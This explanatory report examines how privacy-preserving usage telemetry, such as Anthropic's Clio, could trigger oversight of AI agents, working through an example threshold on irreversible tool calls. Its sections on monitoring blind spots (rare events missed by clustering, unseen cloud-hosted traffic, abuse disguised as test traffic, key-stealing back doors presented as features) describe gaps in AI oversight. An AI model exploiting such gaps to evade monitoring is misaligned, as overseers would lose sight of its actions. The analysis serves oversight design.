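# Privacy-preserving usage data as a basis for triggering responses to AI agents

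## What a deployment-based trigger has to measure, and who holds the data

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling another company's software or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, uses this definition but notes that the field has not agreed on one. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree: a system has more of it the more it acts directly in the world, pursues long-term goals and works with little human instruction. The tool-based definition is cruder but easier to count with, because each time an agent uses a tool it sends a request, known as a tool call, that can leave a record. An agent that books a flight might make one call to search for fares, another to enter the passenger's details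 and a third to pay.

A deployment-based trigger is a rule that requires a set response, such as an outside audit or stricter safeguards, once a measure of real-world use crosses a stated threshold. Governments that want to tighten oversight as agents take on more consequential work could use one to decide when. The measure comes from usage telemetry, which consists of records of how people use a deployed system and statistics computed from them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information used to monitor a model after release into data on its integration and use, data on use inside particular applications, and data on incidents and wider effects. Telemetry covers integration and use, while incident data arrive only after something has gone wrong.

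Most telemetry on agents is in the private logs of a few AI companies, so whoever writes a deployment-based trigger usually cannot observe the quantity it depends on.

### Measured use and tested capability

The best-known thresholds in AI regulation apply to the model itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes thresholds on training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model), on capability and on risk. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above which a provider, the company that runs a model and serves it to others, must evaluate the model and take on further duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that compute appeals to regulators because it is a number that correlates with capability, and because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. The paper also calls compute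 an imperfect proxy for risk, suited to a first filter. A measure of agent use is also a number, and it is more directly related to the harm that regulators worry about, but it exists only after release, and outsiders cannot verify it without some access to the logs.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under controlled conditions, and it can be run before release. A trigger tied to one can therefore fire before any customer uses the model, which is an advantage over any trigger based on use. But Chan and colleagues point out that users and businesses fine-tune a model, connect it to outside tools and arrange its calls so that it pursues goals better, and that testing before deployment does not account for this. Two agents built on the same model may differ greatly in what they can do. Some harms also show up only in aggregate. If many firms let agents screen and hire job candidates,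 a bias in those decisions might be noticeable only when the firms' decisions are examined together.

Anthropic's study compares a capability estimate with a measurement of use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, and only one stretch in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes. METR's figure is the time a human would need, while Anthropic's is the time the agent ran, so the gap between them doesn't measure unused capability. Still, a rule based on METR's result and one based on the length of real sessions could trigger responses at quite different dates. Measures of use can also miss rare harms, because one disastrous action among millions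 of harmless ones barely changes an average. This is a reason to use such a trigger alongside capability tests rather than instead of them.

### Rules that already tie a response to use

One rule of this kind now applies to ChatGPT. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a service that reaches 45 million average monthly users in the EU becomes liable to extra duties. OpenAI declared that ChatGPT had reached that number, and the European Commission gave the company until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, 31 August 2026). The duties include risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). They also note that the declared figure of 159.1 million counts only people who use ChatGPT's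 search function, who are only part of its EU user base because much chatting involves no web search. The omission made no difference here because the count was so far above the threshold, but it would have decided the outcome for a service near it.

China has a lower threshold for a narrower group of services. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), and require a safety assessment and a report to the authorities before launch. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the duty applies again when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The EU AI Act also has a use criterion. The annex that guides decisions on which models pose systemic risk presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users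 there have access to it. The annex also lists autonomy and access to tools, but as part of evaluating a model's capabilities, and it doesn't measure how often anyone uses them.

None of these rules concerns what agents do. The closest is S. 5051, a US Senate bill about agents that people appoint to act for them online. According to DLA Piper (2026), the bill uses a threshold of 50 million US customers or subscribers in any of the previous 12 months to determine which online platforms must maintain an interface for such agents. The threshold therefore measures the size of the platform an agent visits. The bill would also require agents to keep real-time auditable records, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Those records could feed a trigger based on agent activity, but the bill's threshold doesn't use them.

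AI companies have also proposed triggers, based on AI's effects rather than its use. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) suggests tiers of government support keyed to the unemployment rate, with one set of measures at roughly 5% and a stronger set at roughly 10%. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* calls for support that expands automatically when disruption from AI exceeds defined thresholds. Anthropic has some of the best usage data in the world, but it chose the unemployment rate because people understand it and governments already measure it regularly. The framework adds that official statistics do not yet track AI adoption quickly or finely enough, and it calls for reporting requirements for AI companies, including Anthropic.

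The companies' own safety policies do not fill the gap, judging by one case in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The policy reviewed there lists unexpected patterns of use after release as a key risk to track, but sets no threshold at which the company would have to act.

### An example trigger

Suppose a rule requires a provider to undergo an outside review once more than 1% of its agents' tool calls in a set period are irreversible. To apply it, a regulator needs a definition of "irreversible", the length of the period, the number of irreversible calls, the total number of tool calls, and someone to count them.

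Irreversible actions are hard to define. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorts agents' tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools directly change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Only action tools are likely to do anything irreversible, but most of what they do can be undone. An edited file can usually be restored from an earlier version, but a sent email can't be recalled. A tool's name isn't enough to tell whether its actions are reversible. A general-purpose tool that clicks a mouse can open a menu or confirm a payment, and deleting a database is reversible only if there is a backup. Whether an action is reversible is also separate from how serious it is. A meeting reminder sent to ten colleagues is irreversible but hardly matters, and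 if a trigger counts every email, emails will make up most of its total. A botched change to a hospital's records may be correctable but still hurt someone before it is corrected.

To get the numerator, someone has to classify tool calls as reversible or irreversible. Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 calls and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, which would put the company just under the threshold. Because irreversible calls are so rare, small classification errors matter a lot. Suppose the true share is 0.6% and the classifier catches every irreversible call but also mislabels one in 200 reversible calls. The false alarms add about half a percentage point, so the reported share is 1.1% and the review begins even though the provider never crossed the threshold. A classifier that misses irreversible calls would instead understate the share.

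The share of tool calls that are irreversible can change with the total number of calls, even if the number of irreversible calls stays the same. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 tool calls, 8,000 of them irreversible. If its customers start using it for more programming and add 500,000 harmless file edits, the share falls from 0.8% to 0.53%. This is a realistic concern because software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and Anthropic warns that counting by call gives extra weight to deployments that work through long chains of small steps. Counting whole sessions would reduce the effect, but Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which requests to its public API (the interface through which other companies' software calls its models) belong to the same session. A limit on the absolute number of irreversible calls would avoid the dilution, but it would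 also catch large providers simply because of their size.

Existing laws already differ on the measurement period. The Digital Services Act uses average monthly users, which smooths out a brief surge, while S. 5051 uses any single month above its threshold in the past year, so one surge is enough. The choice matters because agent use can change quickly. The number of Claude Code users, for example, doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The count can come from the provider itself, as it did when ChatGPT was designated on the basis of a figure that OpenAI declared. A count of users is fairly simple to define, but a count of irreversible actions requires a judgement on every call, and the provider would be making that judgement about itself.

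### Who can see what

The example trigger refers to "a provider's" tool calls, but providers do not see all the calls their models make. Many businesses use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts other companies' models. AWS's *Data protection* page states that model providers have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and the model's replies. This applies even to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for which Anthropic requires that a human be able to review the traffic. AWS's *Data retention* page specifies that AWS keeps the content, may review it itself and does not pass it to Anthropic. A count from Anthropic's logs alone would therefore omit calls made through Bedrock. If banks or hospitals prefer to buy through a cloud host, the missing calls could well be the more consequential ones.

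Anthropic reports that even on its own API, it cannot determine whether the financial trades Claude orders are executed. It suspects that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests. A person may also review an agent's work at a later stage that the logs don't show.

The table shows each party's position. The blind spots of the product company and the customer follow from their places in the chain, but no study has measured them.

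| Party | What it can see | One thing it cannot see | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and tool calls on its own API and in its own products | Whether a trade that the agent ordered was executed | Anthropic |
| Company that builds a product on the model | The agent's inputs and outputs within that product, if it chooses to keep them | How agents behave in other companies' products built on the same model | Chan and colleagues |
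| Cloud host | Prompts and outputs that it retains for the models it hosts | Calls that customers send directly to the model provider | AWS |
| Operator of the website or tool | The requests that reach its service, and what came of them | The rest of the agent's task, including steps it took elsewhere | Chan and colleagues |
| Customer | Its own instructions and the results it receives | How often other customers' agents take the same kind of action | Chan and colleagues |
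| Government | Published figures, public tool listings and download counts | Whether anyone's agent ever calls a downloaded tool | Stein |

Whoever counts irreversible calls needs both the request and its outcome to classify a call with confidence. For a trade, the provider has the request and the exchange has the outcome. The company that built the trading product may have both, but only for its own customers, and it can't see the total used as the denominator. Joining these records would give a better count than any party could produce alone. However, several companies would then be exchanging details of what identifiable people asked their agents to do, which is a much larger intrusion than any single log.

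Governments have the least information about agent use. Stein, who tracked 177,436 publicly listed agent tools, writes that governments do not understand how people use agents or for which consequential tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a system for reporting incidents after release would reduce the information gap between government and industry. Incident reports would give a regulator some of the harmful cases, but not the total amount of agent use it would need to calculate a rate of harm.

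### Why providers seldom publish usage data

Providers could close part of the gap by publishing the data they hold. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for summarising many conversations into group-level descriptions without staff reading them, and gives four reasons why this is difficult. Users share sensitive personal and business information with AI systems, so any analysis of their conversations is in tension with their privacy. Reading the conversations is repetitive work that can expose human reviewers to distressing material. Competitors could learn about a provider's customers from published figures, so companies have a reason to withhold those figures even when publication would serve the public. Providers also receive millions of messages a day, which is too many for people to review.

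Technology can remove some of the four reasons more fully than others. Automated analysis directly addresses scale and the strain on reviewers. It can also reduce the privacy risk, though only testing can show by how much. It does not address competition, because rivals can still learn which industries are buying from a perfectly anonymous statistic. For the example trigger, the motive not to publish gets stronger as the reported share approaches 1%, because publication would then bring an outside review as well as a commercial disadvantage.

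According to Anthropic (2026), outside researchers usually rely on public datasets, which skew toward casual use, or on analyses that AI companies choose to release, which often answer the companies' own questions. Anthropic was announcing an alternative, a pilot in which three outside institutions studied its usage data in aggregate form. The 0.8% figure comes from a company-released analysis, for which Anthropic chose the definition, drew the sample and supplied the model that sorted the data.

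## How a provider can summarise conversations without staff reading them

A provider has to turn private conversations into categories and counts before it can publish figures on use. Large providers now have AI models read the conversations, and their researchers see only the models' output. How well this protects users depends on how much of each conversation remains in that output. Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented system of this kind, because Tamkin and colleagues published its prompts, tests and estimated costs.

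### One conversation, step by step

Suppose the owner of Fern's, a ten-person bakery in a small town, asks Claude to write an email asking her landlord for two more months to pay the rent. She explains that her husband has been in hospital. Claude has access to her email account and sends the message once she approves the draft.

Clio starts from a random sample of conversations. In some runs, Anthropic sampled conversations directly, so each was equally likely to be included. In others, it sampled Claude's replies and took the conversations they came from, so a conversation with nine replies was about nine times as likely to be included as one with a single reply. Sampling by reply would therefore give more weight to long agent sessions.

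If the sample includes the baker's conversation, Clio extracts attributes from it, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. A simple program can work out some facets, such as the number of turns, but others require a model to answer a question about the conversation. In 2024 this was Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, which read the transcript and described the user's overall request in at most two sentences. For the baker, the answer might be that the user wanted a letter asking a landlord for more time to pay rent. It should leave out the bakery's name and the husband's illness.

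A second model converts this summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that serve as the text's coordinates. Texts with similar meanings get nearby coordinates, even if they share few words. The baker's summary would be close to a request to renegotiate a lease and far from a question about Python code.

Clio then sorts the points into groups, or clusters, with an algorithm called k-means, where k is the number of clusters. The algorithm picks k provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, reassigns the points, and repeats until little changes. This reduces the sum Σ‖x<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>i</sub>‖², where x<sub>i</sub> is the position of conversation i and c<sub>i</sub> is the centre nearest to it. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them well. Anthropic does not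 publish its values of k, because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

A larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024) wrote a two-sentence description of each cluster and a name of at most ten words. It first read 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside it, which helped it identify what was distinctive. The baker's cluster might be named "Draft letters negotiating rent and lease terms".

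A large run can produce thousands of clusters, so Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to a parent and renames the parent to fit its contents. The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor at each level. For example, a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top has 100 in the middle. The baker's cluster might sit under "Write business correspondence", and analysts could find it through a tree or a zoomable map.

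By this point the conversation is one unit in a count. The record of the sent email, the irreversible action that the example trigger is meant to capture, has probably been lost because Clio extracted only the user's request. To count such actions, an analyst would have to extract them separately.

### Four layers of privacy protection

Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation, so the bakery itself is covered. Clio applies four protections:

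1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out identifying details and proper nouns.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations. It needs both minimums because one person could hold a hundred conversations about the same landlord. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on attacks against Clio, uses 50 conversations as an example of a minimum.
3. The model that describes each cluster gets the instruction to omit private information again.
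4. Another model grades each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (entirely general), and Clio removes descriptions that reveal private information. "Help Fern's bakery delay its rent" would probably score 2, because it points to a specific business.

Only the minimum group size is a mechanical rule. The other protections depend on language models to recognise identifying details, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a detail one model misses may get past the next one too. They offer test results instead of a mathematical guarantee because such guarantees are difficult to apply to free-text descriptions, though *Urania* (2025) has since presented a similar pipeline with a mathematical guarantee.

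### How Anthropic tested the system in 2024

The main accuracy test used artificial chats whose topics were known in advance. Anthropic's researchers chose 20 broad topics, and Claude wrote 19,476 chats about them in 15 languages. Clio clustered the chats without access to the topics, and was then given the 20 topics and assigned each cluster to one of them. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with an expected 5% for random guessing.

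On a second set of chats about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness on these subjects explains much of the drop, partly because it also made the artificial chats worse. The lower figure is more relevant to oversight. Both figures may overstate the system's accuracy, since chats written by Claude are probably tidier than real users' chats.

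Staff did read 200 real conversations to check Claude's summaries, half chosen at random and half flagged by safety tools. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. This is worrying for measuring agents, because they often work through long sessions.

In the privacy test, an automated grader found private information in about 10% of raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The paper's text gives the sample as 5,000 conversations, but its table of runs lists 25,000. The grader had earlier classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the researchers had made the private examples in that set by inserting fictional details into ordinary cluster descriptions. Clio's own final check uses the same grader, so both the check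 and the test would miss any kind of leak that the grader cannot recognise.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, including $45 for reading and summarising them. They assumed an average of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per conversation. Agent sessions can be much longer, because agents read files and the output of their tools. At the same prices, reading 100,000 sessions of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $2,500. That is very little for a large AI company, so cost is a weak reason not to measure agent use.

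### From descriptions to counts

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a researcher now writes a fixed set of questions and Claude answers them for every conversation in the sample. The system still clusters the answers to open-ended questions, but it tallies the answers to multiple-choice and numerical ones. Clio could already do some of this in 2024, such as recording a conversation's language, but Anthropic had not yet published its advice to use fixed categories for measuring how common something is and clusters for understanding what each category contains.

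Cluster sizes are unstable because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. A trigger tied to the size of a cluster could therefore fire after one run and not after another, with no change in what users did. Small variations in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic across several clusters. The system also merges clusters that are too small to release, so some published clusters combine unrelated activities. Each conversation goes into a single cluster, although Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai covered several topics.

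A fixed question would work better for the example trigger. The provider could ask Claude whether the assistant took an action that nobody can undo, and allow the answers "yes", "no" and "unclear". The baker's conversation would then count as a "yes" because Claude sent the email. The question would have to apply to each tool call to match the trigger exactly, since a conversation may contain hundreds of calls and only one irreversible one.

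The result would still depend heavily on how the question is worded. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor, so such questions need an option like "nothing notable". Open-ended results are also biased towards alarm. In the prompts used to name clusters, clear descriptions of harm are "slightly preferred", and a cluster of conversations in which Claude merely agreed with users may end up labelled "uncritical sycophancy". The published accuracy figures cover only questions about a conversation's topic, so the 94% result does not show how reliably Claude would recognise an irreversible action.

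Mistakes in the wording of a question are hard to catch, and the resulting statistics are harder to correct, because researchers cannot read the conversations. Anthropic had its outside partners try their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

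The results published in 2024 covered only consumer chats, but by June 2026 Anthropic had also applied the method to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a Stanford study run through Anthropic's tool, examined 17 attributes of 249,834 conversations, including how critical the task was and how much friction the user met. For less common behaviour, a preliminary screen can narrow the sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looked for signs that AI use disempowers people, started with about 1.5 million interactions and kept 110,233 after screening. After a privacy audit by outside researchers, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in future studies.

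### The same tool in safety work

Tamkin and colleagues explain that when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and the automated check of cluster descriptions, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. According to Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, this is a different version of Clio, and only a small number of authorised staff can view the results. These safety runs also cover some traffic from Anthropic's API, but they exclude certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep prompts and responses after processing them.

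One safety run found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a tool that examined conversations one at a time would have missed the pattern. Authorised staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were acting together and removed them. Anthropic does not act against accounts automatically based on clusters alone, because a cluster can include people who have done nothing wrong.

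Anthropic also used Clio to look for risks from agents. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, and its safety team ran Clio on conversations in which Claude did so, looking for risks that testing had not anticipated. The team then adjusted its safeguards and acted against some accounts. This response to real-world agent use resembled what a deployment-based trigger would require, but it depended on staff judgement rather than a numerical threshold.

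Anthropic also used Clio to look for errors in its other safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 sampled conversations was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with how often the classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. However, the classifiers often flagged harmless job applications and Dungeons & Dragons games, and they caught only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A similar comparison could show which kinds of tool call a classifier of irreversible actions gets wrong. People would still need to review a sample, because the comparison checks one model's judgement against another's.

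One tool therefore produces both anonymous statistics and leads for enforcement. Anthropic controls the settings and access rules that separate the two uses. Some information also passes from research to enforcement, because Anthropic shares aggregated results with its Safeguards team when a research run finds violations. The baker can expect researchers not to read her messages, but someone else at Anthropic might be able to. Traceable results are of some use to a regulator, because a provider could follow a surprising count back to the actions behind it.

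### What the system can miss

Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. It is also poor at finding rare behaviour, including a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. For example, if a cluster contains 2,000 conversations about organising files, an agent might have deleted the wrong folder in 10 of them. The model that names the cluster reads 50 random summaries, so it has only about a 22% chance of seeing any of those 10. Even if it sees one, a single summary out of 50 is unlikely to affect a ten-word name.

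Tallying answers to a fixed question avoids that problem, because Claude examines every conversation in the sample. But the sample may leave out the event. If a provider analyses one conversation in a hundred, a one-off disaster has a 1% chance of being included. A sample can still give a good estimate of the rate of common actions like sending emails.

Clio also cannot determine what users really intend or what happens after a conversation ends. Tamkin and colleagues describe its results as preliminary and say they need further validation before anyone bases decisions on them. A deployment-based trigger would base decisions on such results, so it would need more validation than the 2024 tests provided.

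### How OpenAI and Microsoft do it

OpenAI's best-known study of its users, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), sorted messages into categories set in advance. It sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts and took one message from each. An internal tool called Privacy Filter removed personal information, then AI classifiers labelled each message, for example by whether it was related to work. The classifiers used up to 10 earlier messages as context, which might show that a request for "10 more" meant more ideas for a day out with teenagers. The researchers saw the labels but never the messages.

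OpenAI's method removes private details before classification, whereas Clio's first model reads the original conversation and is instructed to leave them out of its answer. A label such as "writing" can also reveal much less than a written description. But with fixed labels, researchers can only count what they thought of beforehand. If agents started doing something unexpected, Clio might put it in its own cluster, while OpenAI's classifiers would assign it to "other" or the nearest existing category.

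Chatterji and colleagues excluded banned accounts, deleted conversations, and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training. This is reasonable for a study of ordinary use. However, the same exclusions could hide some of the most harmful activity from a trigger, because banning an abusive account would lower the provider's count.

Microsoft's studies used similar methods. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 5.5 million sessions of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant used mainly at work. The sessions were processed in an "eyes-off" environment where nobody could read the raw data, and only aggregate figures left it, after a privacy and compliance review. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, automatic filters removed details such as phone numbers before the researchers received the data.

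| Study | What the classifying model reads | What researchers see | Minimum group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | The conversation, including private details | Cluster descriptions and counts | A set number of accounts and conversations |
| Chatterji and colleagues | One message and up to 10 earlier ones, with personal information removed | Labels | 100 users, for employment data |
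| Counts and colleagues | One prompt with three others as context, or the whole conversation, depending on the analysis | Approved aggregate figures | 5 users from 5 customer organisations |
| *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | Conversations with identifiers removed | Classifier outputs and simple text measures | More than 200 users |

Two newer OpenAI projects extend its approach. OpenAI Signals, launched in February (OpenAI, 2026), publishes regular statistics on ChatGPT. It combines automated labels and minimum group sizes with differential privacy, which adds enough noise that a result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. Its first release covered only consumer use. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) applied automated classifiers to Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, and included both business and personal accounts. The researchers did not read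 users' messages. They printed a job title from a business account only if it appeared in at least two outside organisations or among OpenAI's own staff, because an unusual title can identify a person.

These business studies show that providers can analyse at least some corporate use without exposing raw conversations to researchers, but coverage is still uneven. Counts and colleagues excluded educational institutions and data that Microsoft keeps isolated under its EU Data Boundary, so a European regulator could not treat their results as representative of European use. The companies also report different units. Chatterji and colleagues measured shares of messages, Counts and colleagues measured shares of prompts and work activities, and many of the Codex figures are shares of users. If a regulator applied a single 1% threshold to all of them, which company had to undergo a review could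 depend on the unit used.

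## What provider logs have shown about agents

The closest published match to the example trigger is Anthropic's February 2026 study, which estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. That estimate comes from the company's public API, where thousands of customers run agents they designed. Anthropic could examine 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls there, from many fields, but only each call in isolation. Most of the findings on how long agents run and how closely people supervise them come from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, though nearly all of them were about software. Because the two sets of figures describe different agents, nobody can combine them to work out, for example, how many irreversible actions happen during long unsupervised runs.

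### A million tool calls

Claude classified each API call after reading its context, including the customer's standing instructions to the agent and the conversation up to that point. It found that 0.8% of calls looked irreversible, 73% showed signs of human involvement, and 80% had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, back-office automation 9.1%, and finance and accounting 4.0%, according to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study.

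Anthropic treats 73% as an upper bound on the share of calls with a human involved. When its researchers checked labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. A forum moderation agent, for example, reads messages from people who don't supervise it. If the errors run mainly in that direction, at least 27% of the calls had no human involved, and a rule that relaxed requirements for agents labeled as supervised would be too lenient.

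Human involvement was also lower on more complex tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having human involvement, compared with 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom.

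Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the study published averages for clusters of similar calls. Agents that moved reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8 for risk. Agents that traded cryptocurrency averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each score, so that Claude could consider factors the researchers had not foreseen, and it advises readers to compare the scores with one another rather than take them literally. A threshold such as "average risk above 5" would therefore have no stable meaning, and a provider could cross it just by switching to a model that scores more harshly.

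### Why a single call is hard to interpret

Anthropic cannot reliably group API requests into sessions because its customers build the agents that send them. Suppose a shop's agent handles a refund by sending one request to read the complaint, another to check the order and a third to pay the customer. If the shop's software shortens the conversation history between requests, or passes the job from one agent to another, the three requests may have little in common. Anthropic can see each one but can't be sure they belong to the same refund.

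The example trigger counts calls, so it doesn't need sessions. But a count of calls can't show whether a hundred irreversible actions came from one runaway agent or from a hundred agents that each acted once. It can also miss harm that results from a series of individually harmless steps. If an agent reads a customer list, compresses the file and uploads it to an outside server, the sequence suggests theft even though each step is routine in office work.

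Realistic tests cause a different problem, because their instructions and tool calls can look the same as those in real use. For example, before a company lets an agent issue real refunds, it will usually try the agent on invented customers and a dummy payment system. Anthropic's classifications do not separate tests from real use.

Suppose that 12,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 tool calls look irreversible, but 3,000 of those are tests. The measured share is 1.2%, so the example trigger fires. Without the tests, the share would be 0.9%. The provider would face a review partly because its customers tested their agents carefully. But ignoring everything that looks like a test would let abusers disguise their activity as testing. The riskiest cluster in the study was back doors for stealing access keys, presented as ordinary software features. Customers could label their own test traffic, but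 someone would have to check the labels.

### How classifier errors could set off the trigger

False alarms can push the measured share over the threshold even when the classifier also misses some irreversible calls.

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 tool calls, of which 5,000, or 0.5%, are truly irreversible. Its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.6% of the 995,000 harmless calls. It flags 4,500 irreversible calls and 5,970 harmless ones, so more than half of the 10,470 flagged calls are harmless. The measured share is 1.05%, which sets off the example trigger even though the true share is half the threshold.

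In general, if *p* is the true share, *s* the proportion of irreversible calls that the classifier catches and *f* the proportion of harmless calls that it wrongly flags, the measured share *m* is

*m* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards to the true share:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The table applies this formula to Anthropic's 0.8%, using hypothetical error rates.

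| Irreversible calls caught | Harmless calls wrongly flagged | True share if the measured share is 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.22% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.78% |
| 70% | None | 1.14% |

The same published figure could thus come from a provider far below the threshold or from one already above it. A larger sample would not help, because the uncertainty about the classifier is many times larger than the uncertainty from random sampling. With nearly a million calls, sampling adds an uncertainty of only about 0.02 percentage points either way, if the calls are independent.

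To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.6% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 23,000 harmless calls. Anthropic's researchers could not read customers' data, so they validated the classifications on internal data where they could. Those error rates may not hold for customers' agents. For example, a classifier that recognises irreversible steps in programming could still do badly on hospital bookings.

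Checking only flagged calls would take less work. In the example, reviewers who read 1,000 of the 10,470 flagged calls would find that about 430 were irreversible. Scaling up from that sample gives a share of about 0.45%, well below the threshold. This corrects for false alarms but not for the irreversible calls the classifier missed, and the reviewers would need permission to read customers' data.

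Error rates can also change over time. If an older classifier wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless calls, the provider in the example would have reported 0.65%. Replacing it with one that wrongly flags 0.6% of them would raise the reported figure to 1.05%, even if agents behaved the same way. A provider would have to run both classifiers on the same calls for a while to tell a change in measurement from a change in behaviour.

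### How people supervise a coding agent

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Auto-approval is a product setting, so a provider could count it without relying on a model's judgment, which makes it a more dependable measure than irreversibility.

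The increase is harder to interpret. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

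The people compared also used the product at very different rates. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. The data fit Anthropic's view that trust grows with practice, but they do not show how much any one person changed.

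On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic argues from these results that regulators should not require human approval for every action, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument has some merit, since people who approve hundreds of steps are unlikely to read each one.

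Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that a person's presence is a poor guide to how closely anyone checks the work. According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), interactive agents were running six hours for every hour that employees worked by August 2026. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A classifier could correctly report human involvement in all of this work even if nobody had read much of it.

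### How new users can hide long runs

In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it, and suggests that users were also gaining trust and attempting larger tasks. Anthropic saw a similar trend in its internal use. From August to December, Claude's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

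The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Anthropic suggests that new users may have changed the mix of sessions, and that people returning from holiday may have switched from open-ended hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

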